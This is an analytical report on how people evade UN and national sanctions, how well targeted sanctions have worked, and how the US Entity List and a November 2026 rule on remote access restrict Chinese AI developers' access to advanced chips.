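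A single conversation exposed Flemming as a stand-in but did not reveal the owners behind PLC. The panel pointed out that PLC's banks might know who they were, since Liberian law required banks to identify their customers. But UN investigators cannot compel a bank to open its files, so they depend on a government to do it.

A rule based on ownership percentages can fail even when the shareholders' names are public. Khaled Saleh held 49% of an Emirati company, Raydan Investments, and an Emirati citizen held the other 51%. The Yemen panel concluded that the Emirati was a sponsor, brought in because the law then barred foreigners from owning the whole company. Only Khaled and another brother had power of attorney. A majority-ownership rule would therefore have wrongly identified the sponsor as the person in control. U4 describes a Russian oligarch who reduced his stakes in American companies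 to below the limit and kept control by organising other shareholders' votes. Buyers of restricted AI chips can similarly put an unlisted company between themselves and the seller.

Investigators usually find such arrangements by their unusual features. Transcrime, a research centre whose work U4 summarises, found that 33 people under Russia-related sanctions held declared shares in 1,402 European firms. These firms had more layers of ownership, more trusts and more links to names in leaked financial files than similar companies did. Investigators can use these signs to decide where to look, but many lawful businesses have them too.

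### Banks and governments abroad

To move money abroad, a listed person needs a foreign bank that will accept it and a foreign government that either doesn't notice it or doesn't act. Sometimes the bank releases the money before the paperwork is done. When the UN added Grace Minor, a Liberian associate of Taylor, to its freeze list in August 2004, she had an account at Barclays Bank of Ghana. The bank released 90% of the balance within 15 days. Ghana did not approach the sanctions committee about payments to her until a year later.

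The UN Panel of Experts on Liberia could not determine whether Taylor was hiding money or had none. He tried to flee his exile in Nigeria in March 2006, allegedly with a large amount of cash, but after his arrest he told the court trying him for war crimes that he could not afford a lawyer. The panel had heard credible allegations that he had investments in Nigeria. It repeatedly asked the Nigerian government to let it visit and look into them, but got no reply.

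A government may freeze accounts it knows about and still be unwilling to discuss a visitor. Khaled Saleh passed through Oman early in 2016, and witnesses saw him making financial transactions. The Yemen panel wrote to Oman five times that year for details and had received no answer when it finished its report. A year later, Oman accounted for $25.8 million of the $35 million in Saleh family assets that governments had frozen worldwide.

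Many countries carry out sanctions badly. According to research that U4 cites, the Financial Action Task Force had assessed how well 127 jurisdictions carried out financial sanctions against terrorism by May 2022, and only 19 were effective enough.

### Income from the state

An asset freeze forbids others to pay a listed person, but it has little effect on someone who controls a public treasury. While Taylor was in power, foreign shipowners paid Liberia to register their ships under its flag. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Liberia Violating Sanctions* describes how UN investigators traced four payments from the registry's American agent to San Air General Trading, a company involved in arms shipments to Liberia. The transfers stood out because the agent did not normally pay private accounts.

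The state oil company was another source of cash. Investigators found vouchers for more than $400,000, which Snowe had approved as managing director, that were supposed to cover travel by the head of the transitional government, Gyude Bryant. The vouchers show that the money left the company, but not who kept it. Bryant denied receiving any of it (UN Security Council, 2006). Snowe insisted that he had handed it all over, and said that anyone who asked Bryant for a receipt would have lost his job. Liberia's justice ministry later began proceedings against Snowe over more than $1 million in company funds.

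Freezing personal accounts achieves almost nothing against people like the Houthi leaders on the Yemen list, who hardly needed foreign banks. Witnesses told the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen that three of them claimed not to be bothered by the sanctions, because they had no passports and no traceable assets to freeze. They dealt mainly in cash, and their movement collected taxes, customs duties and telephone revenue across much of the country. In 2018 the panel estimated that the Houthis might control at least $1.6 billion a year in state revenue, not counting taxes.

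People can keep such wealth after they leave the office that produced it. According to a statement on the website of the Pakistan Mission to the UN, investigators found in 2013, ten years after Taylor lost power, that Urey and another listed man still had considerable resources and could undermine peace in the region. The investigators were less sure whether either man wanted to.

### Protection and evasion in the Western Balkans

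*Beyond the Blacklist* (Scaturro and Đorđević, 2025) is the fullest recent study of how listed people combine these methods, though it covers people listed by national governments rather than the UN. It counts 152 American and British designations of people and businesses in the Western Balkans between 2017 and May 2025, all but seven of them American. Its seven case studies, written for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, draw on expert interviews, company records, court files and investigative journalism. The study found that the listed people typically combined economic manoeuvres, such as moving assets to relatives, with political protection.

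The study describes well how people adapt, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they do, because its seven prominent cases, several of them national politicians, are unlikely to be typical of the whole list.

US and British sanctions also differ legally from a UN listing. Serbia's road agency breaks no Serbian law when it pays a company that only those two countries have sanctioned. Novi Pazar-Put, a construction company belonging to a network of sanctioned Serbs from northern Kosovo, has won 391 public contracts since 2021, 39% of them from the road agency.

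One member of the network, Milan Radoičić, did give up his shares in its main company, Inkop, but only after he had publicly claimed responsibility for an armed attack on Kosovo police in September 2023. By then he had been under US sanctions for almost two years. The new owners were two brothers who were also under sanctions. Scaturro and Đorđević treat this as a transfer to proxies, but it would not have helped hide the company from the US Treasury. Its main effect was probably to remove a notorious name from a company that depended on public contracts.

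Scaturro and Đorđević describe the network's finances as largely intact, but by their own figures Inkop's net profit fell by 58% between 2022 and 2024, and Novi Pazar-Put's by 44%. They do not establish whether sanctions contributed to these declines.

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people around Milorad Dodik, then president of the Serb-run entity Republika Srpska, relied more on new names. The United States sanctioned three of the family's companies on 20 October 2023. Within four weeks one of them, Agape, had reappeared as Agape Best under another relative. By the end of April 2024 the second had a new name and the third was merging into another firm. An automatic search for listed names could miss the new businesses, but they kept the old addresses and lines of work, so anyone who compared the registry entries could see the connection.

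### The listing as propaganda

A politician can also turn a listing to his advantage. Dodik presented the sanctions as foreign interference and himself as a defender of his people. An American lobbying firm that Republika Srpska hired described the sanctions as an attack on Christian identity. The United States and Britain barred Sali Berisha, Albania's opposition leader, from entry over alleged corruption. He sued the US secretary of state in a Paris court and, when he lost, said he had been defending the dignity of the Albanian people.

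This tactic needs an audience that already distrusts the government behind the listing, and media willing to carry the message. It is public by design, so it is easy to spot, but it is much harder to tell whether it works. Scaturro and Đorđević argue that sanctions can strengthen their targets at home, but the election results they report do not settle whether this happens. Berisha's coalition came second in Albania's May 2025 election, with 50 of 140 seats. Tom Doshi, another Albanian party leader under American sanctions, said nothing about them in that campaign, and his party's vote rose by a third.

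In the closest UN example, media loyal to Saleh reported in late 2016 that he had asked the Security Council for permission, and for a UN aircraft, to attend Fidel Castro's funeral in Cuba. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen checked and found that the sanctions committee had received no such request.

### Why the remedies differ

Public registers of companies' real owners, banks that know their customers, and penalties for people who hide assets for others all make concealment harder. Those penalties are often weak. Britain's financial sanctions office received 463 reports of suspected breaches in almost two years and imposed two fines, totalling £45,000, according to U4. Governments can also list the proxies, but listed people can easily replace them. Slobodan Tešić, a Serbian arms dealer under American sanctions since 2017, used front companies, which American officials discovered when the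 companies tried to collect money. In 2019 the United States sanctioned nine of his associates and their firms. Journalists have since linked him to other companies, including one registered to his daughter. That company's profit rose from €256,000 in 2023 to €1.66 million in 2024. Tešić denied owning another of the companies and said he was only helping friends.

Better information does little to stop people from protecting those on the list. Serbia's road agency did not need an ownership register to learn who was behind Novi Pazar-Put. Enforcers have to make protectors face consequences, or find someone else who has more to lose. The measures against Dodik had little effect for years. Then, in March 2024, a US Treasury official visited Bosnia and publicly warned its banks to drop sanctioned customers, and banks began closing accounts. Dodik's son-in-law later bought minority stakes in two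 banks, and neither would open an account for him.

From April 2024, Republika Srpska's amended labour code allowed employers to pay sanctioned staff in cash through the post office, which was less exposed to US Treasury penalties than banks were. Its leaders also hired lobbyists in Washington, and the United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik in October 2025.

Investigators can find all of a listed person's hidden money and still recover none of it if the government of the country where it is held does not act. By January 2018 the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen had traced about $198 million of Saleh family money to the United Arab Emirates and knew which son was managing it. The only freeze it could confirm there covered ten bank accounts holding $166,000.

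## How well UN targeted sanctions have worked

The investigations in Liberia and Yemen show how some listed people evaded UN sanctions, but not how common evasion is. Panels of experts look where they suspect a breach, and they have little to report about someone who simply loses the use of his bank account. Nobody seems to have counted how many listed people evade their sanctions, despite the common claim that they usually get round them through political connections at home.

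### The evidence for "usually"

In *The Politics of Sanctions*, a policy brief on UN sanctions, Chesterman and Pouligny (2002) wrote that most local actors develop ways of circumventing sanctions, which can cancel out the intended effects. By local actors they meant anyone in the target country with something at stake, including people who traded informally just to survive. Their evidence on evasion is thin. The brief drew on two off-the-record meetings in Paris and London, and aimed only to record the sense of the discussion and their own interpretation of it. Several of their examples came from countries under total embargoes, such as Iraq and Yugoslavia, and lists of named individuals were still fairly new at the time.

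In Chesterman and Pouligny's account, rulers who can no longer buy goods legally turn to illegal markets. Some use their political power to take over the black market themselves, with the sanctions as cover. They then profit from the sanctions, which is worse than escaping them. Chesterman and Pouligny gave no figure for how often this happens. They said there was too little research on why people circumvent sanctions and asked for more.

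Much of the brief is about whether governments want sanctions to work. In May 1991 the British prime minister, John Major, said that Britain would veto any weakening of the sanctions on Iraq while Saddam Hussein remained in power. Saddam therefore had little to gain by complying with the Council's resolutions, and sanctions can fail for this reason even if nobody evades them.

Almost ten years later, a review by Drezner (2011) still found no systematic evidence that targeted sanctions got better results than the older kind, and little scholarship on how targets subvert them.

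### Sixty-three episodes

The most thorough attempt to measure UN sanctions began in 2009, when Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert formed the Targeted Sanctions Consortium with about 50 other scholars and officials. Its database covers all 23 UN regimes of targeted sanctions imposed between 1991 and 2014. According to the Graduate Institute, Geneva's *Targeted Sanctions*, its judgments on effectiveness stop at 1 January 2014, ten months before the Council listed Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen. The institute planned an update for 2025–26, according to its *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*.

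A sanctions regime can last for decades, and its purpose can change in that time. The Council first imposed sanctions on Somalia in 1992, and twenty years later the original targets no longer mattered. The researchers therefore divided the 23 regimes into 63 episodes, periods in which the measures, targets and purpose stayed much the same. A new episode normally starts with a new Council resolution.

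The codebook, Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), explains how the researchers identified which of the three purposes (coerce, constrain, signal) the Council had in each episode. An episode counts as coercive if the resolution makes specific demands, such as that a rebel group join peace talks. The researchers inferred an intention to constrain from both the resolution and the people and goods it restricted. For signalling, they considered how clearly the Council stated a norm and how stigmatised the targets felt.

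They then graded each purpose separately on a scale from one, for a target that the sanctions left unaffected, to five, for full compliance. The Brown Daily Herald's *Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions* (2013) reported Biersteker's description of the scale at a panel discussion in January 2013. The researchers also had to judge how much the UN sanctions had contributed to a good outcome.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) gives preliminary rates from the 56 episodes coded by then. The later rates are much lower. *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*, by Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018), gives the overall rate, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk report the rates for each purpose.

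| Purpose | Effective, 2012 figures | Effective, later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 10% |
| Constrain | 42% | 27% |
| Signal | 43% | 27% |
| Overall | 31% | 22% |

The overall figure of 22% is close to the average of the three later rates, so it probably describes how often the sanctions achieved a given purpose. It doesn't mean that the other 78% of episodes achieved nothing, since sanctions can fail to coerce a target and still keep weapons away from him.

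The fall in the signalling success rate since 2012, from 43% to 27%, is too large for the seven additional episodes to explain. All 56 early episodes had signalling as a purpose, and about 24 of them were rated successes. If all seven additional episodes had been failures, the rate would have dropped only to 38%. A rate of 27% implies about 17 successes out of 63, so the researchers must have reassessed some of the earlier episodes or divided them up differently. They had warned in 2012 that the results were preliminary, and that a database like theirs consists of thousands of "semi-subjective judgments". The later figures deserve more trust than the early ones, but a careful team could probably still reach figures that differ by several percentage points.

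Other studies, which use whole countries as cases, find similar or slightly higher success rates. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2001), in *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions*, judged five of fourteen UN cases partially effective. In an American collection of almost 200 cases, most of them not UN sanctions, about one in three succeeded. Each team chose its own definition of success, so the rates are less comparable than they look.

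The differences between types of sanctions may be more useful than the averages. Five of Cortright and colleagues' fourteen cases were arms embargoes alone, on Sudan, Liberia (until 2001), Rwanda, Yugoslavia (in 1998), and Ethiopia and Eritrea. All five had little or no effect. The other nine cases included five partial successes. In the consortium's early results, arms embargoes were the UN's most common measure and also among the least effective, unless the Council restricted individuals or commodities as well. Bans on trade in diamonds seemed to work very well. So did secondary sanctions, which punish a country for helping the target, though the Council has seldom used them.

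This record is discouraging for an AI listing, which would work mostly like an arms embargo. It is not decisive, because rifles are easy to find and a war zone has many borders. Still, it gives little reason to expect a ban on supplies to work without enforcement.

### Why the rates do not measure evasion

The database gives each episode one set of scores, however many people the Council listed during it, so a 22% success rate does not imply a 78% evasion rate. An Al-Qaida episode with hundreds of names counts the same as a Guinea-Bissau episode with eleven. About 17 of the 63 episodes had no measures against individuals, and in some others the Council authorised such measures but named nobody.

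The consortium noted in 2012 that evasion took place even where sanctions were relatively effective. A rebel leader who smuggles in half the weapons he wants has evaded the embargo, but it has still kept the other half from him. Sanctions can also fail without being evaded. The asset freeze did nothing to the Houthi leaders who had no foreign accounts.

The researchers collected information on how targets coped with and evaded sanctions. Their 2012 report lists common methods, including front companies, trade through third countries, stockpiling and reliance on family members, but doesn't give how often targets used each one. The closest figures are for unintended consequences. In the preliminary data, the researchers found more corruption and crime in 62% of episodes and stronger authoritarian rule in 53%. These figures fit Chesterman and Pouligny's account of rulers who take over the black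 market, but they don't show how many listed people did so.

It is also hard to tell what the sanctions themselves achieved, because the Council did not rely on them alone in any of the 56 episodes. Negotiations were under way in more than 90% of the episodes, peacekeepers were present in 59%, someone used military force in 55%, and international or special courts were involved in 46%. Other sanctions, usually from a regional organisation or a single government, came before the UN's or added to them in 82%. If a warlord signs a peace agreement while under indictment and with foreign troops outside his capital, a researcher has to estimate how much the asset freeze contributed.

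Libya in the 1990s is the standard example of sanctions that worked without a war. The Council wanted Libya to hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and Libya eventually did. But Chesterman and Pouligny point out that the United States and Britain also made concessions. African governments were threatening to defy the UN's flight ban, and Nelson Mandela and the victims' families were pressing for a settlement. In August 1998 the two governments agreed to a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law, which was much less than they had first demanded. We cannot know whether Libya would have accepted that offer without the sanctions.

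Any policy is hard to compare with what would have happened without it. The database also probably makes sanctions look less effective than they are, because it leaves out cases where the threat of sanctions was enough. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threats work better than sanctions already in force, and report that a threat of sanctions helped persuade Saleh to give up Yemen's presidency in 2012. Chesterman and Pouligny also thought, on anecdotal evidence, that outsiders have most influence just before they impose sanctions. If this is right, the consortium studied mainly targets who had already decided not to give in.

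The available figures do not prove the claim about political connections. It may well be true of presidents and ministers, who have the connections, but it is less likely to be true of the middle-ranking officials and businessmen who make up much of the UN's lists.

### What listed people report

Researchers who study sanctions on individuals usually ask whether being listed changed people's behavior. Peter Wallensteen and Helena Grusell examined 450 people on eight UN lists dealing with armed conflicts and found that they complied with the Security Council's demands no more often than the targets of other sanctions, for whom estimates range from 20% to 34%. Most of the people listed were middle-ranking officials or private go-betweens, and their average rank fell over time. Wallensteen and Grusell attributed the poor results partly to this, because junior officials don't have the power to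 end a war.

A few researchers have interviewed people on sanctions lists. *The Design and Impacts of Individual Sanctions* (Portela and Van Laer, 2022) reports eleven interviews that Van Laer conducted in 2018 with people formerly or still under sanctions, six in Côte d'Ivoire and five in Zimbabwe. Only two, both Ivorian, had been on a UN list. The other four Ivorians were on the European Union's list, and the Zimbabweans were under EU and American sanctions. The UN never imposed sanctions on Zimbabwe.

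The two UN cases are more informative than a sample of two usually is, because Van Laer spoke to a quarter of the people on the Council's Ivorian list. The list had three names until March 2011, when the Council added five during the fighting that followed Laurent Gbagbo's refusal to leave office.

One of them, a senior politician, said there was no way to evade the sanctions, because one cannot travel in secret. He called the travel ban a great political handicap at a time when his side needed to regroup. He thought the asset freeze was even worse, since a person without money cannot travel anyway. The other, a former youth leader, said that without the travel bans his side could have carried its fight into neighbouring countries. His account of how the bans constrained his side is more credible because he had no wish to flatter the sanctions committee.

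The Ivorians on the EU list complained mostly about money. One could not pay rent or send the children to school, another stopped receiving a salary, and banks at home blocked the accounts of a leader of the women's wing of Gbagbo's party. In Zimbabwe, people who owned companies or worked with the countries imposing the sanctions suffered most.

Portela and Van Laer give two reasons why the measures hurt so much in Côte d'Ivoire. First, West African states and their shared central bank cooperated unusually closely against Gbagbo's government. Second, after Gbagbo's arrest in April 2011, his rival Alassane Ouattara took power and kept the assets frozen, so the listed people no longer had political protection at home. In Liberia, by contrast, the new government had frozen nothing three years after the Council acted against Charles Taylor's associates.

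None of the eleven said the sanctions had changed their political views, except to deepen a mistrust of the West or the UN. The senior Ivorian politician became more moderate after Gbagbo's arrest, but he attributed this to the situation in the country. Others used their listing to gain support. The youth leader said it made him more popular, and a Zimbabwean member of parliament recalled that "Down with the sanctions" became a chorus among supporters. A former Zimbabwean minister said he would have felt slighted if the EU had left him off its list.

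Long lists seem to have encouraged this solidarity. By January 2011 the EU had listed 85 people and 11 organisations over the Ivorian crisis, and its Zimbabwe list reached 203 people and 40 organisations in 2009. When nearly everyone in the leadership is on a list, nobody gains much by breaking with the others, and the moderates who might have argued with the hardliners are under sanctions too. One Ivorian said hardliners treated colleagues who came off the list as collaborators.

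Several people also did not know why they were listed or what they could do about it. A threat is unlikely to change someone's behaviour if he never hears of it, and some people learned of their listing from the newspapers. The EU had announced it in its official journal, which few people in Abidjan are likely to have read.

The eleven volunteers are a small and possibly unusual group. Van Laer found them through his contacts, and some of the people he approached declined. Portela and Van Laer suspect that less culpable people were more willing to talk, and most interviewees said they had no influence over policy. They also had reasons to exaggerate their hardship and to deny that pressure had influenced them. The interviews covered how the sanctions affected people's lives, careers and politics, but a former minister would be unlikely to reveal where he had put his money.

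Portela and Van Laer cite a study by Erica Cosgrove, whose earlier interviews with two other people on UN lists produced similar answers. Golley, a lawyer from Sierra Leone, said the listing had damaged his professional standing but had not changed his allegiance. Carbah, a former Liberian minister, saw his listing as almost a service, because it proved his loyalty to Taylor's government and ended any suspicion that he was close to hostile foreign powers.

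### Judging a list that only withholds something

In most of these disappointing cases, the sanctions failed to coerce. The interviewees did not change their opinions, their leaders did not discuss concessions, and the Council rarely got what it demanded. A government that lists an AI developer only to deny it chips is not seeking changed opinions or concessions, so its list should be judged by whether it constrains the developer. By that standard, the listing of the Ivorian youth leader worked, although it left him angrier and more popular.

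Several faults that ruin a coercive listing therefore matter much less when the aim is to deny access. The developer need not understand why it is on the list, and it doesn't matter whether its managers feel ashamed or its engineers rally round them. A long list also matters less, since nobody is waiting for moderates to break away. However, the government must not claim more than this in public. Sabatini and Isard (2025) describe concerns that competing goals and hyperbolic language have created unrealistic expectations of sanctions. If a minister announces that a chip ban will make a rival country give up advanced AI, the ban will almost certainly fail to meet that goal.

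The 27% success rate for constraint does not predict how well such a list would work, because UN sanctions have mostly tried to keep money and ordinary weapons from people who had many other sources of both. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that embargoes work better on valuable products that the target cannot replace or buy elsewhere. Their figures for sanctions against whole countries are only a rough guide to a single firm. Those sanctions succeeded almost half the time when trade between the two sides was worth more than 10% of the target's economy, compared with a third of the time overall. An AI developer that buys nearly all its chips from suppliers under the listing government's control is in an even weaker position, at least until it finds other suppliers.

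Sanctions usually become less effective the longer they last. In the same country-level data, about 40% of the successes in changing behaviour came in the first year, and about 60% of the failures had lasted more than three years. Part of this pattern arises because governments lift sanctions that have succeeded and leave the others in place. But targets also adapt, and those who expect sanctions stock up beforehand, as an AI developer with a year's warning can do with large numbers of chips.

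To judge whether a list constrained a developer, an evaluator would want to know how many chips it obtained, how much extra it paid and how long it waited. The evaluator would also need to estimate what the developer would have obtained without being listed, perhaps from its earlier purchasing plans or from a similar developer that wasn't listed. Governments could collect much of this data from manufacturers and cloud providers, which is more than the consortium had for most warlords. The chip counts would be least reliable for developers that bought through proxies, because their purchases would be recorded under other names, and a developer that evaded the sanctions could look the same as one that couldn't get chips.

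## How the United States denies firms advanced chips and rented computing

The American Entity List is the nearest thing to a sanctions list for AI developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, created it in 1997 to stop sales to foreigners who might be helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The agency later widened it to cover other threats to American interests. BIS added SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, in October 2019, and Zhipu, one of China's leading developers of large AI models, in January 2025. But companies that could not buy American chips could still rent access to them. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against such rentals that does not name specific companies.

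### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members are officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, in some cases, the Treasury. Any of these agencies can propose a name. The committee normally votes within 30 days, and a simple majority is enough. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. A single objection does not block a name, as it does on a UN sanctions committee, and no foreign government has a vote, so a company cannot count on the kind of protection that China gave Masood Azhar.

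The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chairs the committee, which also reviews customers seeking advance approval. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened advance approval to foreign data centres. Once approved, a data centre could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted, is acting or poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. The company need not have broken any law. This standard is much lower than the one the EU's highest court set in the Kadi case. BIS gives the company no hearing beforehand. It publishes the company's name, known aliases, addresses and a short explanation, and the listing usually takes effect at once, which leaves the company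 little time to stock up.

Each entry states which goods need a licence and how officials will treat applications. Most entries cover everything subject to American export rules, including American goods anywhere in the world and some foreign goods made with American technology. The seller must apply for the licence and commits a crime by knowingly shipping without one. The listed company keeps its bank accounts and may still sell its products to Americans.

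Many entries carry a "presumption of denial", which is not a ban but means that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the government approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, although most of Huawei's purchases were under this presumption, according to documents that a congressional committee released. Suppliers do not always ship everything a licence allows. The alternative to a presumption of denial is case-by-case review, in which officials start with no fixed answer.

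The government can change how it reviews licence applications without changing who needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved applications for certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The number of listed companies is therefore a poor guide to how much they can buy.

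### Coming off the list, and what a court can do

A listed company can write to the committee's chair to request removal. It might argue that BIS made a mistake, that the company has new owners, or that it has stopped the conduct that led to its listing. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove it, so one agency can keep a company on the list, as one government can on most UN lists. The company cannot appeal the decision within the department.

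BIS sometimes removes companies that change their conduct. It listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network-monitoring equipment, in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used its products for mass web monitoring and to target human rights activists and politicians. Sandvine changed its leadership and began pulling out of dozens of countries, and BIS removed it that October. The listing coerced Sandvine, which could give up those customers and stay in business. A company that BIS lists for building advanced AI would have to give up its main product.

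US courts give listed companies much less protection than European courts gave Kadi. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its legal powers, but foreign companies with no presence in the United States have few constitutional rights. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS listed in 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, argued that the 2018 law did not permit listings for human rights abuses. In July 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because it thought this argument would probably fail, without examining whether the allegation of forced labour was true.

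Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, fared better because it was on a different list. In January 2021 the Defense Department named it a Chinese military company, a decision that judges could review in the ordinary way. The department relied largely on Xiaomi's work in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. A judge found this evidence inadequate and suspended the restrictions in March, and the government took Xiaomi off the list in May. Some entries on the Entity List might also fail if judges could review the evidence.

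### Why a company could rent what it could not buy

An Entity List entry applies to transactions in goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a computer remotely sends in data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

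That was a reasonable way to read rules about shipments. It became important once AI developers needed thousands of specialised chips and the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, was renting access to Nvidia chips it could not buy. Chinese companies later turned to data centres in South-East Asia as well. Those data centres could still legally serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until November 2026 (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

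BIS narrowed the gap in stages. In May 2025 it warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that a cloud provider would use their chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. About a year later it said it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China, including their operations in other countries. This stopped a Chinese company from taking delivery at a subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. A data centre without a Chinese parent could also still buy new chips and rent them to Chinese developers.

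### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force on 19 November 2026 and adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo.

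More than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, are under such an embargo, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Officials review applications case by case.

American export law defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. The government can infer this awareness when a supplier deliberately ignores warning signs or avoids learning the facts, so a chip seller that never asks who will use a new data centre in Johor takes a legal risk. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Still, a supplier that makes honest enquiries may not have the required knowledge if a front company gives it convincing false answers.

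The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. If a Chinese company owns a firm in Dubai, which owns a cloud customer in Singapore, the rule covers the Singaporean customer. BIS does not need to know that this customer exists, let alone write its name on a list, and the owner gains nothing by setting up another subsidiary with a new name. Section 744.24 restricts a class of customers by the location of their headquarters and contains no names. This saves BIS from having to keep up with new companies, but the rule also covers a Chinese drug company that has done nothing wrong. (The Affiliates Rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries, is under suspension.)

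BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because it considers them less dangerous. But these systems run on the same chips as other AI models, and a company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops large language models, could use the chips for both. To apply the exemption properly, a data centre would have to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

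The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. Export law treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so a data centre that imported its chips for Malaysian hospitals needs a licence before it provides large amounts of computing to a Chinese developer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply, so the rule also covers a server assembled in Taiwan around American chips.

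Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS can refuse them more chips, but it has no simple way to switch off the ones they have. A data centre that expects to keep growing therefore has more reason to comply than one that already has all the chips it wants.

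### What the threshold means in chips

Section 744.24 applies only above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the peak number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest TPP.

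Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that came out in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

So about 760 H100s cross the threshold. (TPP excludes the doubled speed that Nvidia also advertises, which assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros.) The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so only 334 of them cross the threshold. Because BIS set the limit in processing performance, it does not loosen as chips improve.

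This is a low ceiling for training a frontier model. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips of the H100's class three months. 758 such chips would need more than ten years, since they could manage only roughly 10^25 operations a year. The ceiling is fairly generous for running a trained model. A data centre could fill 41 servers with eight B200s each and stay below the limit, and each server could hold a model with a trillion weights. The rule therefore does much more to stop a Chinese company from training a large model abroad than from running one there.

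A customer who rented just under the limit at each site would need more than 40 sites to assemble 32,000 H100s. BIS tried to prevent this by adding together "linked data centres", meaning sites whose operators network them to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Training across sites requires fast connections, which also make the sites count as linked. But a company that wanted to run a finished model for many users, or to try out many small experiments, would not need such connections and could divide its work among unrelated providers with little loss. Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key matters for industry to comment on, and suggest that operators consider keeping the computing they sell to restricted customers separate from the rest.

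### Licences for five more countries

Under the rule, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Diversion means that controlled goods end up with a user, or in a use, that the government did not authorise.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need this licence as long as the exporter meets reporting requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. Microsoft can therefore receive chips for a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor can. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so section 744.24 would still apply if Microsoft wanted to rent more than the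 threshold amount to a Chinese company from that data centre.

The rule also limits how chip factories and packaging firms can show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip. It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its control on model weights. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

### The argument for it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a logical extension of the old ones. If the United States does not want a Chinese developer to own 32,000 advanced chips, letting it use the same chips remotely makes little sense. BIS argues that large amounts of computing power could help train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim more narrowly, as keeping companies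 from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

The record of UN sanctions supports covering a whole class of firms, because investigators needed years to trace the proxies of listed people. A headquarters test requires thousands of suppliers and data centres to check who owns a customer before doing business, though some owners may still stay hidden. It also covers ordinary subsidiaries that do not hide their ownership.

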